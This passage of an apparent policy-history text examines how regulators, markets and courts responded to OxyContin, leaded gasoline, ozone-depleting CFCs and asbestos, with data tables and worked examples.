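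The FDA's reasoning also applied only to people who swallowed the tablets whole. The same label carried a warning that crushing the tablets could release a toxic dose, but officials did not expect many people to crush them deliberately. Purdue's own study showed that a drug abuser could extract about 68 per cent of the oxycodone from a 10-milligram tablet for injection. Some of the company's sales representatives told doctors that extraction was difficult.

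Nobody has clearly established who wrote the sentence about abuse. Purdue Pharma (2017) quoted testimony from one of its witnesses, who believed that someone at the FDA had added it on their own initiative. The FDA's medical reviewer, Curtis Wright, left the agency soon after the approval, worked for another drug company and joined Purdue in 1998. Purdue paid him at least $379,000 in his first year, according to a prosecution memo that Bustle describes. His move to Purdue does not prove that he did the company a favour, and the refusal of a "better" claim is some evidence that he did not. But an official who may want an industry job has a reason to stay on good terms with drug companies, even without an offer.

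The quality of the other evidence is also disputed. In *How FDA Failures Contributed to the Opioid Crisis*, Kolodny (2020), who has been an expert witness against opioid makers, counts only one adequate and well-controlled trial, which lasted two weeks. Purdue Pharma (2019) counts 24 studies, six of them well controlled, with more than 700 patients in all. By either count, the FDA had no study showing that OxyContin was less addictive than other opioids.

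### Promotion and pain guidelines

Purdue's marketing to doctors centred on the label's sentence about abuse, as Marketplace's *How one sentence helped set off the opioid crisis* (2017) recounts. Sales grew from $45 million in 1996 to $1.5 billion in 2002. Annual prescriptions for non-cancer pain rose from about 670,000 in 1997 to 6.2 million in 2002. In 2001 the average sales representative earned a $55,000 salary and a $71,500 bonus.

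The FDA was supposed to monitor this promotion, but companies generally did not need its approval before using an advertisement. In 2001 it received about 34,000 pieces of promotional material for all drugs. The following year it had 39 staff positions to oversee drug promotion, or one for roughly every 870 pieces received in 2001. Purdue distributed 15,000 copies of one video without submitting it to the FDA. Purdue submitted a second version in February 2001, but the FDA did not review it until GAO asked about it twenty months later.

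A physician in the video claimed that opioids cause addiction in fewer than 1 per cent of patients. Many such claims traced back to a five-sentence letter from 1980 by Jane Porter and Hershel Jick, who had found four documented cases of addiction among 11,882 hospital patients given an opioid. The letter had no data on people who took opioids at home for months. In 2003 Wright, by then a Purdue executive, testified that he still believed addiction to OxyContin was rare. ProMarket traces his opinion to federal guidelines that had relied on the letter.

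Doctors also had good reasons to take pain more seriously. The World Health Organization had been warning since 1986 that pain was undertreated. In 1995 the American Pain Society, which later listed Purdue among its donors, recommended checking pain as a "fifth vital sign". The main body that accredits hospitals introduced standards for treating pain in 2001, and Purdue was one of two drug companies that helped pay for its educational programmes on pain.

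State medical boards could discipline reckless prescribers, but in 1998 the Federation of State Medical Boards had advised them not to judge prescribing by quantity and duration alone. This advice protected conscientious doctors but made it harder for boards to act on the clearest sign of overprescribing. Four boards in the worst-affected region told GAO they did not track complaints by drug, so they could not tell how many concerned OxyContin.

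By 2001 the FDA had received enough reports of abuse to remove the sentence from the label and add its strongest type of warning. The next year it asked ten outside experts whether to stop companies from marketing opioids for common chronic pain. Kolodny reports that eight of the ten had financial ties to drug companies. The panel advised against the change.

### Quotas and suspicious orders

The DEA sets a yearly limit on the amount of oxycodone that American companies may produce. It based these quotas partly on sales, so growing sales, including pills that ended up with drug dealers, supported larger quotas. DEA officials told GAO that they had no direct measure of how much patients legitimately needed. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Drug Enforcement Administration's Regulatory and Enforcement Efforts* (2019) gives these totals:

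| Year | Oxycodone quota (kilograms) |
|---|---|
| 2002 | 34,482 |
| 2013 | 153,750 |
| 2016 | 139,150 |
| 2017 | 101,500 |
| 2018 | 95,692 |

Even after the cuts, the 2018 quota was nearly three times that of 2002.

Manufacturers and wholesalers also had to report suspicious orders, such as a pharmacy suddenly buying far more than usual. The DEA built a central database for these reports in 2008. About 1,400 companies were required to report, but the Inspector General found reports from only eight in the database. The others sent theirs to local DEA offices, where staff could not find them. Those offices had no access to the database until 2017. Meanwhile, wholesalers sent nearly nine million hydrocodone pills in two years to one pharmacy in Kermit, West Virginia, a town of about 400 people.

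A separate system recorded ordinary shipments, but some companies reported only quarterly, and the DEA had to wait up to a year for complete data. From 2013 the agency rarely used its power to suspend a supplier immediately, and in 2016 Congress made immediate suspensions harder to justify.

### Deaths that the records missed

The main warning network for drug abuse collected emergency-room data from 21 metropolitan areas, but most early reports of OxyContin abuse came from rural Appalachia and Maine. The network's figures were about a year old and usually did not identify brands. By February 2002, the DEA had verified 146 deaths involving OxyContin nationwide in 2000 and 2001. One newspaper had counted more than 200 in Florida alone from autopsy reports.

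Deaths were difficult to attribute to a particular drug, even with an autopsy. Purdue Pharma pointed out in 2002 that most of the people who died had also taken other drugs or alcohol. The standard codes for causes of death grouped oxycodone with hydrocodone and morphine, and heroin could be mistaken for morphine because the body converts it into morphine. In many years, a fifth or more of overdose death certificates named no drug. The economist Christopher Ruhm estimated that the official count of opioid deaths in 2014 was too low by about a fifth.

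Officials closed two other warning systems as deaths increased. In 2007, the DEA ended a database that collected reports from medical examiners, because the health department argued that its own network held the same information. The health department then discontinued that network in 2011. GAO's *Prescription Pain Reliever Abuse* (2011) notes that CDC declared an epidemic of prescription drug overdoses that same year.

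### Pills, heroin and fentanyl

Deaths came in three overlapping phases. Prescription opioids caused most of the increase until 2010, heroin deaths then rose sharply, and from about 2013 illicitly made fentanyl replaced much of the heroin. These are CDC's figures, rounded:

| Year | Prescription opioids | Heroin | Synthetic opioids such as fentanyl | All opioids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 3,400 | 2,000 | 700 | 8,000 |
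| 2010 | 14,600 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 21,100 |
| 2017 | 17,000 | 15,500 | 28,500 | 47,600 |
| 2022 | 14,700 | 5,900 | 73,800 | 81,800 |

The columns do not add up to the total because a death involving two kinds of opioid appears in both, and some death certificates do not specify the kind. Total opioid deaths grew by about 17 per cent a year from 2013 to 2017. The Inspector General's report gives 71 per cent, but that was the rate for deaths involving synthetic opioids.

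Opioid deaths fell to about 54,000 in 2024. Deaths from all drugs, including cocaine and methamphetamine, were about 79,000 that year and about 73,000 in the twelve months to August 2025, according to provisional counts for the later period.

### States with triplicate forms

The timing suggests but doesn't prove that OxyContin started the epidemic, because many other things changed in the late 1990s. *Origins of the Opioid Crisis and Its Enduring Impacts* (2022), by Abby Alpert and three colleagues, provides a better test. When OxyContin went on sale, California, Idaho, Illinois, New York and Texas required doctors to prescribe the most tightly controlled drugs on triplicate forms, with one copy each for the doctor, the pharmacist and the state. Doctors disliked the paperwork and the scrutiny. Purdue's internal documents show that the company expected poor sales in these states and suggest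 that it marketed less there.

Alpert and her colleagues compared how overdose deaths changed after 1996 in the five triplicate states and in the other states. In the years after OxyContin's launch, the triplicate states received less than half as much of the drug per person. Their overdose death rates had been higher than those of the other states before 1996, but then grew much more slowly and soon became lower. The gap persisted for twenty years, although the last of the five states had dropped its triplicate forms by 2004. The researchers estimated that the other states would have had about a third fewer overdose deaths if OxyContin had entered them as slowly.

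Five states are a small sample, and they could have differed from the rest in other ways. Fentanyl spread first in the East, and three of the five states are in the West or Southwest, so the gap after 2013 is weaker evidence than the earlier gap. Still, the reversal soon after 1996 is hard to explain without OxyContin.

### The 2010 reformulation

In August 2010 Purdue replaced the original OxyContin tablets with a version that was much harder to crush or dissolve. The FDA required the company to study whether this reduced abuse, addiction, overdoses and deaths. In 2013, before it had evidence of the effect on deaths, the FDA accepted a label describing the new tablets as harder to inject or snort. It also refused to approve generic copies of the original, which protected Purdue from cheaper competition.

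Alpert, David Powell and Rosalie Pacula (2018) compared states where many people had misused OxyContin before 2010 with states where few had. Misuse fell more in the first group, as Purdue had intended, but heroin deaths also rose more there. They attributed up to 80 per cent of the national increase in heroin deaths over the next few years to the new tablets. William Evans, Ethan Lieber and Patrick Power (2019) found in monthly data that heroin deaths began climbing the month after the change. They calculated that the new tablets led to one heroin death for each prescription opioid death they prevented.

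The exact share is uncertain because Florida was closing clinics that sold opioid prescriptions for cash at about the same time, and heroin was becoming easier to buy. But the two studies used different methods and both found large-scale substitution.

A simple example shows why making a product safer can fail to save lives. Suppose that 1,000 people misuse a pill that kills 1 per cent of them a year, and that heroin kills 3 per cent of its users. The pill disappears, some people switch to heroin, and the rest stop using opioids:

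- deaths before = 1,000 × 1% = 10
- deaths after = people who switch × 3%

If more than 333 people switch, deaths increase. The new tablets could also have stopped other people from starting, a benefit that would take years to appear. In 2021 Powell and Pacula looked for this benefit and found that overdose deaths were still growing faster in the states where misuse had been most common, as fentanyl replaced heroin.

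When a product has created dependence, officials need to offer treatment before they cut the supply. Removing lead from gasoline did not require this step, because drivers were not addicted to lead. Methadone and buprenorphine, two opioids that prevent withdrawal, greatly reduce the risk of death. Yet as Edens, Garcia Vassallo and Heimer (2024) point out, American policy has restricted opioids for treating addiction more than opioids for pain. Until 2023, a doctor needed special permission to prescribe buprenorphine for addiction, but not to prescribe OxyContin for back pain.

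### Supply, despair and the illicit market

The economists Anne Case and Angus Deaton grouped overdoses with suicides and alcoholic liver disease as "deaths of despair", which they linked to the long decline in work and community life among Americans without a college degree. Some evidence supports this link. Atheendar Venkataramani and colleagues (2020) studied 112 manufacturing counties and found that five years after a car plant closed, opioid deaths among working-age adults were about 85 per cent higher than expected.

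However, most counties did not lose a car plant, and overdoses rose across the country. Ruhm compared economic and drug trends in all counties from 1999 to 2015 and concluded that worsening economic conditions explained less than a tenth of the increase in drug deaths. Despair also does not explain why deaths grew more slowly in states with a particular prescription form. Distress probably affected where the pills did the most damage. In parts of Kentucky, a patient could buy a tablet for about $2 and sell it for as much as $25, which was a strong temptation in a poor county.

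The illicit market played a much larger part in the later deaths. Nearly 80 per cent of people who began using illicit opioids in the 2000s had first misused a prescription one, but only a small minority of those who misused pills went on to use heroin. By 2015 about a third of people entering treatment for opioid addiction had started with heroin. Mark Tyndall and Zoë Dodd, in an essay in the AMA Journal of Ethics (2020), blame prohibition and stigma for paralysing the response to overdoses, and prohibition does leave users with drugs of unknown strength. OxyContin created much of the early demand, but regulators could not have stopped fentanyl by controlling pills after 2013.

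Purdue also needed doctors to write the prescriptions. Noah (2019) argues that the medical establishment deserves more of the blame than many commentators recognise. This is fair, though many of those doctors relied on a label the FDA had approved.

### Patients in pain

In 2016 the CDC advised doctors to avoid high opioid doses for chronic pain or justify them carefully. Insurers, pharmacies and some states turned this advice into fixed limits, and some doctors cut off patients who had taken opioids for years. Alicia Agnoli and colleagues (2021) examined the records of 113,618 patients on stable high doses. Patients whose doctors reduced the dose had 9.3 overdoses or withdrawal episodes per 100 person-years, compared with 5.5 among the others, and about twice the rate of mental health crises. Doctors may have reduced doses for patients who were already in trouble, so the reductions may not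 have caused the whole difference. In 2022 the CDC revised its advice, warning against rigid limits and abrupt reductions.

The case for caution with new patients is much stronger. In 2018, 22 years after OxyContin went on sale, Erin Krebs and colleagues reported a trial in which 240 veterans with chronic back pain or arthritis took either opioids or other painkillers for a year. Opioids improved daily functioning no more than the other drugs did, and patients taking them reported slightly worse pain and more side effects.

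## Substitutes and the cost of change: leaded gasoline and ozone-depleting chemicals

The drugs that did as well as opioids in Krebs's trial were mostly old generics such as paracetamol, which no company had much reason to promote. A substitute speeds up correction most when its owner will profit from the change.

In the earlier lobbying example, ten firms each earned $15 million a year from a harmful product, and a $1 million campaign could shift the chance of a ban by ten percentage points. Suppose one of the firms has patented a substitute and would earn $40 million a year if a ban forced customers to buy it. A ban would then raise its profits by $25 million a year, so campaigning for one has an expected gain of $2.5 million. The victims still have no lobby, but the firm now has a financial reason to pay for a campaign that would also help them.

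People who own equipment designed for the old product may refuse a substitute that is just as good and just as cheap, because switching would also mean paying to replace the equipment. This lock-in weakens as equipment wears out, which gives regulators a reason to start with rules for new equipment.

### Why alcohol lost to lead

Engineers in the 1920s knew that ethyl alcohol (ethanol) also stopped engine knock. Environmental History's *Special motives for new fuels* describes blends with 10 to 20 per cent alcohol. General Motors had planned for a switch to alcohol. Kovarik (1994), in *Charles F. Kettering and the Development of Tetraethyl Lead*, reports that the company expected oil to run short by the 1940s or 1950s and wanted high-compression engines that could burn alcohol efficiently. It dropped the plan when oil proved plentiful.

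Alcohol cost more than gasoline, and producers could not make enough of it, as the energy scholar Vaclav Smil explains in Engadget's *Hitting the Books*. A 10 per cent blend needed about 379 cubic centimetres of alcohol per gallon, compared with three cubic centimetres of the lead additive. Refiners who added alcohol would also sell that much less of their own gasoline.

Anyone could distil alcohol, but General Motors held patents on leaded fuel. According to Kovarik, its researchers knew of other anti-knock additives and believed they could make more money from lead. In 1925 Thomas Midgley told fellow chemists that tetraethyl lead was the only known material that would prevent knock. Alice Hamilton and Yandell Henderson insisted that there were alternatives, but *Charles F. Kettering and the 1921 discovery of tetraethyl lead* notes that they did not specify any. Most of the company's research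 files were not public until 1991.

Brazil later showed that alcohol could replace lead across a whole country. According to *The Brazilian biofuels industry*, refiners there reduced lead through the 1980s as they blended in more ethanol, and stopped using lead by 1991. Lead in São Paulo's air fell from 1.4 micrograms per cubic metre in 1978 to less than 0.10. But Brazil had cheap sugar cane and a government ethanol programme, so its success does not prove that American refiners could have done the same in 1925. Alcohol would probably have cost them more than lead, though that comparison leaves out the damage from lead, which nobody could then have estimated.

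### Catalytic converters

In 1970 Congress ordered car makers to cut new cars' emissions of carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons by about 90 per cent. Most chose the catalytic converter, a device in the exhaust system that turns these gases into less harmful ones. Lead destroys the converter, so General Motors now needed lead-free fuel for its cars. It also no longer earned money from the lead additive, because it had sold its half of the Ethyl Corporation in 1962.

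In January 1973 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) required filling stations to make some unleaded gasoline available. Most 1975 models had catalytic converters and needed unleaded gasoline, so each car sold added a customer for the new fuel. Owners of older cars could keep buying leaded gasoline, so nobody had to scrap a working car.

EPA issued a second rule that November, this time to protect health. Refiners had to reduce the lead in their gasoline over five years to an average of 0.5 grams per gallon. Bridbord and Hanson recall that when the agency first proposed a health rule in 1972, its staff had trouble finding scientists who would support it publicly.

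### *Ethyl v. EPA*

Ethyl, DuPont and others challenged the health rule in court. They won by two votes to one before a panel of the D.C. Circuit, then lost by five to four before the full court in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976). The decision depended largely on a phrase in the Clean Air Act, which let EPA restrict a fuel additive if its emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare".

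The companies argued that EPA had to prove actual harm, or at least probable harm. Judge J. Skelly Wright answered that a hurricane can endanger a town and then miss it. He wrote that danger depends on both the likelihood of a harm and its severity, so either a small risk of grave harm or a larger risk of lesser harm can justify action.

Ethyl also argued that EPA could regulate lead from exhaust only if that lead was dangerous by itself. Wright imagined a person whose blood contained 60 micrograms of lead per 100 grams, half from the air and half from food. Neither half alone would threaten the person's health, but the total would. If EPA had to consider each source separately, it could hardly ever act against any of them.

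Wright added that officials could not act on "hunches or wild guesses". EPA still had to collect evidence and explain its reasoning, so the burden of proof became lighter but did not shift to the producers. The only finding the law expressly required before EPA could prohibit an additive was that whatever replaced it would not be equally or more dangerous.

### The cut of 1985

The 1973 rule had a weakness. Refiners could average their lead over all their gasoline, including the unleaded kind:

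lead allowed per leaded gallon = average limit ÷ leaded share of sales

With a limit of 0.5 grams and half of sales leaded, each leaded gallon could contain 1.0 gram. If the leaded share fell to a quarter, each could contain 2.0 grams. So the total amount of lead would not fall as drivers switched to unleaded fuel.

The Reagan administration had promised businesses relief from regulation, but in 1982 it tightened this rule. The new limit was 1.10 grams of lead per gallon of leaded gasoline, regardless of how much of a refiner's gasoline was leaded. *Leading the Charge* attributes the change partly to refiners who had already invested in making unleaded fuel and had more to gain from holding competitors to the same standard than from deregulation.

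Lead use still fell more slowly than planned. The EPA had predicted that refiners would use 21.4 billion grams of lead in 1988, but raised its forecast to 35.7 billion (EPA 1985). About 16 per cent of the vehicles that needed unleaded fuel were running on leaded, which ruined their catalytic converters. Leaded gasoline cost about seven cents a gallon less at the pump, although refiners saved less than two cents a gallon by making it.

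In March 1985 EPA ordered refiners to cut lead to 0.50 grams per leaded gallon that July and to 0.10 in January 1986. To estimate the cost, its economists ran a computer model of the refining industry under the old limit and again under the new one, then took the difference. Schwartz, Pitcher and colleagues (1985), in *Costs and Benefits of Reducing Lead in Gasoline*, give these figures for 1986:

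| | Millions of 1983 dollars |
|---|---|
| Less wear on engines and exhaust systems | 914 |
| Medical care and extra teaching for children | 600 |
| Damage from other exhaust pollutants | 222 |
| Better fuel economy | 187 |
| **Total benefits** | **1,924** |
| Refining costs | 608 |
| **Net benefit** | **1,316** |

The estimate for children came from the national blood survey of 1976–80, in which blood lead peaked each summer, when people drove more. After allowing for income, diet and other sources of lead, Schwartz and colleagues estimated that gasoline supplied about half of the lead in Americans' blood. They calculated that the new limit would keep 172,000 children below 25 micrograms per decilitre in 1986, the level at which doctors were supposed to do further tests. Each child above it cost an average of $900 in medical care and $2,600 in extra teaching:

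172,000 × ($900 + $2,600) = $602 million

This estimate left out any benefit to children already below 25 micrograms and the value of preventing lasting damage, so the true benefit was probably much larger. The savings on maintenance alone exceeded the refining costs, so opponents could not defeat the rule just by disputing the evidence on IQ.

Schwartz and colleagues also estimated $5.9 billion in benefits from lower blood pressure in middle-aged men, mostly by valuing about 5,000 avoided deaths at $1 million each. They left this estimate out of the case for the rule because the studies were new. EPA's head of research, Bernard Goldstein, called the link unproven in an interview in EPA Journal's *Phasing Down Lead in Gasoline* (1985). He pointed out that studies of heavily exposed lead workers had not generally found more heart attacks and strokes.

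EPA did not ban leaded gasoline outright because lead might protect the valves of some old engines. The evidence for this was weak. The US Army had run 7,600 vehicles on unleaded fuel for three years, and only three had the suspected valve damage. The final US ban on leaded fuel for road vehicles took effect in 1996.

Makers of lead additives also attacked the substitutes. Some unleaded gasoline contained more benzene, which causes cancer. *Lessons from the removal of lead from gasoline* describes newspaper advertisements by the additive maker Octel headed "Unleaded petrol and cancer", and reports that New Zealand's energy minister began to waver over the phase-out in late 1994. The concern about benzene was legitimate, but lead ruins the catalytic converters that destroy much of the benzene and other carcinogens in exhaust.

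### Trading and banking lead rights

Some refineries could reduce the lead in their gasoline much more cheaply than others. From 1982, a refinery that used less lead than the limit allowed could sell another refinery the right to use the rest.

Suppose a modern refinery and an old one each make a million gallons of leaded gasoline containing 1.3 grams of lead per gallon, and the limit is 1.1. Together they must remove 400,000 grams of lead. Removing a gram costs the modern refinery 1 cent and the old one 4 cents.

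| | Without trading | With trading |
|---|---|---|
| Modern refinery | Cuts to 1.1 grams for $2,000 | Cuts to 0.9 grams for $4,000 and sells 200,000 grams of rights for $5,000 |
| Old refinery | Cuts to 1.1 grams for $8,000 | Stays at 1.3 grams and buys the rights for $5,000 |
| Total cost of removing lead | $10,000 | $4,000 |
| Total lead used | 2.2 million grams | 2.2 million grams |

Each refinery is $3,000 better off, and the total amount of lead is the same. Trading also made the politics easier in 1982, because small refineries that could not afford new equipment could buy rights instead.

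In 1985 EPA let refiners save unused lead rights as well. A refinery that made five million gallons at 0.90 grams of lead per gallon, instead of the permitted 1.10, could bank a million grams. A year later, it could use them to make ten million gallons at 0.20 grams when the limit was 0.10. Banking gave refiners a reason to reduce lead early, and EPA expected it to save about $200 million over three years.

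About 73 per cent of refiners traded lead rights in the second quarter of 1984. Newell and Rogers, in *The Market-based Lead Phasedown*, estimate that trading and banking saved hundreds of millions of dollars compared with similar rules that did not allow them. Trading suits a harm that depends mainly on total national pollution. It can leave one town with dirty fuel for years, but lead rights lasted only a few years and the limit on lead was falling quickly.

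### Spray cans and DuPont

In the mid-1970s, spray cans accounted for more than half of American CFC use, and they were easy to change. Propane and butane cost less than CFCs, although they catch fire, and many products worked just as well with a pump or as a stick. The wax maker S. C. Johnson announced in 1975 that it would stop using CFCs, and then advertised the decision. American regulators announced a ban on most CFC sprays in 1977, and it took effect in late 1978. Canada, Sweden and Norway adopted similar bans, while the European Community settled for a 30 per cent cut.

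CFCs were harder to replace in refrigerators, foams and electronics cleaning, and growth in these uses pushed world production up again in the 1980s. DuPont, the largest producer, made about a quarter of the world's supply. It had promised in 1975 to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health, but it cut back its research on substitutes around 1980, when further regulation looked unlikely. The substitutes would cost more than CFCs, so few customers would buy them voluntarily.

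In 1986 DuPont endorsed an international limit on CFCs and suggested that substitutes could be ready in about five years if there was a market for them. It still opposed a complete phase-out. On 4 March 1988 its chairman, Richard Heckert, rejected a request from three senators to keep the 1975 promise. On 15 March, a panel led by NASA reported that ozone was thinning over the northern hemisphere as well as Antarctica. Nine days later, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

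James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argued in 1997 that DuPont expected to profit from regulation because it was well placed to sell the more expensive replacements. That helps explain its support for a treaty, but not its refusal in early March 1988. The scientific report probably determined the timing, and the prospect of selling substitutes greatly reduced the cost of the decision to DuPont.

### The Montreal Protocol

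Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. It limited both production and consumption, which it defined as:

consumption = production + imports − exports

| Agreement | CFC limits for industrialised countries |
|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | 1986 level from 1989, 20 per cent lower from 1993, 50 per cent lower from 1998 |
| London, 1990 | Phase-out by 2000 |
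| Copenhagen, 1992 | Phase-out by 1996 |

Governments could tighten the limits so quickly because the treaty let them change the schedule for any chemical it already covered without a new round of ratification. If they could not reach consensus, a two-thirds majority could make the change, which bound every member. Originally, that majority also had to represent at least half of the members' consumption. Adding a new chemical still required an amendment, which each country had to ratify.

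Members also had to stop buying CFCs from countries outside the treaty and, later, stop selling to them. This changed the usual incentive to let other countries do the work, because a country that stayed out would lose suppliers and customers.

Poorer countries with low consumption had ten extra years to comply. China and India objected that they would still have to pay for expensive substitutes that Western companies owned. In 1990, richer countries agreed to create a fund to cover the extra cost of switching, with $160 million for the first three years and another $80 million if China and India joined the treaty, which both did. The fund has since paid out more than $4 billion, and every UN member state has joined.

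The substitutes caused a new problem. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) do not destroy ozone, but many trap over a thousand times as much heat as the same weight of carbon dioxide. In 2016, governments used the same treaty to begin reducing them.

### The ozone hole and the negotiators

Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, maintained that the Antarctic ozone hole had little influence on the treaty. Scientists had not yet established its cause, and negotiators deliberately relied on models of gradual global ozone loss instead. NASA announced the main results of the 1987 research flights two weeks after the signing. The political scientist Karen Litfin disagreed, arguing in *Ozone Discourses* (1994) that the hole had created a sense of crisis that made precaution easier to accept, even though delegates agreed to leave it out of their calculations.

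Benedick knew what delegates said in the negotiations, but they could have been worried about something they did not discuss. Litfin's account is plausible but hard to test. The ozone hole's influence is much clearer after 1987. Scientists showed that chlorine caused the hole, and by 1990 governments had agreed to replace a 50 per cent cut with a complete phase-out.

The ozone layer is now recovering slowly. The UN-sponsored scientific assessment released in January 2023 projects that ozone will return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic, if countries keep to the treaty. In 2025, Peiyao Wang, Susan Solomon and colleagues compared the pattern of Antarctic recovery by season and altitude with climate models. They concluded with 95 per cent confidence that the recovery was due to the fall in ozone-depleting chemicals rather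 than natural variation.

### Predicted and actual costs

Companies often warn that a restriction will be ruinously expensive, and government estimates can also be too high. In 1988 EPA estimated that halving CFC use would cost $3.55 per kilogram. By 1993 the goal had tightened to a complete phase-out by 1996, but the estimate had fallen to $2.45. Some electronics companies that had used CFCs to clean circuit boards found that they could stop cleaning them. When refiners began trading lead rights, the price was slightly lower than EPA's model had predicted.

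These examples could be unusual. Winston Harrington, Richard Morgenstern and Peter Nelson (2000) compared predictions with later assessments for 28 regulations, mostly American. The predicted total cost was too high for 14 and too low for only three. But predictions of the cost per unit of pollution removed were about as likely to be too low as too high. Total costs were often lower than predicted partly because the rules removed less pollution than expected, which also reduced their benefits.

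By contrast, rules that used economic incentives, such as trading, consistently had lower unit costs than predicted, and unexpected inventions were an important reason. Trading encourages such inventions because a refinery that can sell its unused rights gains from every cheaper method it finds. The evidence supports scepticism about high cost estimates where companies have room to invent, but it doesn't show that every estimate is exaggerated.

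### Why fossil fuels are harder to replace

Cass Sunstein compared the ozone and climate treaties in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007). He argued that the United States supported the first and rejected the second largely because of what each would cost and gain it. He cited these estimates:

| | Benefits to the United States | Costs to the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | $3,575 billion | $21 billion |
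| Same CFC cuts by the United States alone | $1,363 billion | $21 billion |
| Kyoto Protocol | $12 billion | $325 billion |

On these figures, the United States would have gained from cutting CFCs even if no other country had done so, but would have lost from Kyoto even if every member had complied, partly because the treaty would have prevented little warming. The comparison is inexact because the Montreal benefits include skin cancers avoided well into the next century, while the Kyoto figure relies on economic models that put a lower value on climate damage than many later ones. Still, the costs differed so much that better estimates of the benefits might not have changed the Senate's mind.

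The cost of replacing fossil fuels has since fallen sharply. The International Renewable Energy Agency reported that electricity from new large solar plants cost about 90 per cent less in 2024 than in 2010 and was usually cheaper than electricity from new fossil fuel plants. Sunstein's figures are therefore a poor guide to the cost of cutting emissions today.

Cheap solar power removes only part of the lock-in. A power company can build solar panels instead of a new coal plant, but it also needs batteries or another supply at night. A household with a gas boiler or a petrol car must buy new equipment before it can switch to electricity. The money to build an existing coal plant has already been spent, so a new solar plant has to compete with the coal plant's fuel and upkeep costs alone.

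Ownership of the substitutes is also different. DuPont could close a CFC plant and sell the replacement to the same customers. Most oil and coal companies have no comparable solar panel business, so they have little to gain from a faster switch. China makes more than four-fifths of the world's solar panels and has a strong interest in selling them, but it also burns more than half the world's coal.

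## Lawsuits as late correction: asbestos and tobacco

DuPont gave up CFCs partly because it could sell the replacement. Asbestos companies and cigarette makers had no such replacement to sell, and in the United States much of the pressure on them eventually came from people suing for damages. A lawsuit usually starts after someone has been hurt, so it comes very late when the harm takes a long time to appear, but it does not need a majority in a legislature.

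American injury lawyers usually work for a contingency fee, a share of what the client wins. This partly solves the problem Olson identified in large groups. Each victim may have too little money or energy to investigate a company, but a lawyer with a thousand clients has enough at stake to pay for experts.

### What a plaintiff has to prove

| What the court needs | Why a slow harm makes it difficult |
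|---|---|
| An injured plaintiff | People may fall ill decades after exposure, when the legal time limit for suing has run out |
| A defendant | Many companies sold the same product, and some no longer exist |
| Causation | The disease often has other causes, and nobody can trace a tumour to one fibre or cigarette |
| Breach of a duty | The plaintiff must show what the company knew, or should have known, decades earlier |

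A civil court asks whether a claim is more likely true than false. If the only evidence of causation is statistical, a rough formula gives the chance that the exposure caused a particular person's disease:

probability of causation = (relative risk − 1) ÷ relative risk

Long-serving asbestos workers at Rochdale had ten times the normal risk of lung cancer, which implies a 90 per cent probability that asbestos caused a given worker's cancer. Smokers in the Surgeon General's 1964 report died of heart disease at 1.7 times the rate of non-smokers, which implies only a 41 per cent probability that smoking caused a given smoker's death. If courts required a probability above 50 per cent, every smoker with heart disease would lose, even though smoking had caused thousands of the deaths. This calculation treats each plaintiff as average, and not all courts insist on it, but it explains why lawsuits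 work best for diseases with few other causes, and why a child who had lost four IQ points to leaded gasoline had almost no chance of winning.

### Clarence Borel's case

Clarence Borel worked as an industrial insulator, mostly in Texas, from 1936 until asbestosis disabled him in 1969. Workers' compensation laws generally prevented Americans from suing their employers, so he sued the companies that had made the insulation. Surgeons removed his right lung in 1970, and he died of mesothelioma before the trial. The jury found in his favor and set damages at about $79,000, and the Fifth Circuit upheld the verdict in *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corporation* (1973).

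The judges accepted that nobody could tell which exposure had made Borel ill, because each one could have added to the damage in his lungs. They still held each manufacturer liable for the whole injury unless it could prove which part it had not caused.

Borel had known for years that the dust was bad for him, but he testified that insulators believed it "dissolves as it hits your lungs". The jury found him partly at fault, which at that time barred a negligence claim in Texas. He won under strict liability, a rule that makes a seller responsible for an unreasonably dangerous product even if the seller took care. The judges considered the insulation unreasonably dangerous because it lacked an adequate warning.

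Some published research favoured the manufacturers. A 1945 survey of insulators in Navy shipyards found only three cases of asbestosis and concluded that the work was relatively safe. But 95 per cent of the men had been in the trade for less than ten years, too short for most cases to appear. The court expected manufacturers to know what an expert would know and to test their own products. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary (1973), the court found that scientific knowledge of the danger had been public for more than thirty years.

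### The Simpson letters

Borel's lawyers had to show only that the companies should have known asbestos was dangerous, but in 1977 another plaintiff's lawyer obtained letters showing that two of them had known for decades. In 1935 Sumner Simpson, the president of the brake maker Raybestos-Manhattan, wrote to Vandiver Brown, a lawyer at Johns-Manville, the country's largest asbestos company. "The less said about asbestos, the better off we are," Simpson wrote, and Brown agreed that asbestosis should get as little publicity as possible. In 1949 a Johns-Manville doctor recommended not telling workers that their X-rays showed early asbestosis as long as they could still work.

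The letters made it much harder to blame the deaths on an honest mistake. Juries began to award punitive damages, which are added to compensation to punish a company for serious misconduct.

### How bankruptcy trusts pay future claimants

Johns-Manville, by then called Manville, faced about 16,500 lawsuits when it filed for bankruptcy in August 1982. It was still a working business with large assets, but it expected many more people to fall ill. The filing froze the lawsuits. Under a plan a court later approved, Manville stayed in business and handed cash and much of its stock to a trust, which took over the asbestos claims.

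The Manville trust opened in 1988 and initially paid claims at full value. Within about two years it was nearly out of cash, and a judge stopped most payments. It resumed in 1995 at 10 per cent of each claim's value and cut that to 5 per cent in 2001. Most trusts now try to avoid this by paying everyone the same fraction from the start:

- payment = value the trust assigns to the disease × payment percentage
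- payment percentage = trust's assets ÷ value of all present and expected claims

Suppose a trust has $600 million and expects 12,000 claims worth $200,000 each, or $2.4 billion in total. It can pay 25 per cent of each claim, or $50,000, ignoring investment income. If the trust learns after paying the first 6,000 claimants that there will be 24,000 in total, it has $300 million left for the other 18,000. They get about $16,700 each, a third of what the early claimants received.

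Such errors are likely because the forecasts differ so much. The full study by the research institute RAND describes estimates of American cancer deaths from asbestos in 1985–2009 that ranged from about 40,000 to 229,000. Death certificates did not record mesothelioma as a separate cause until 1999.

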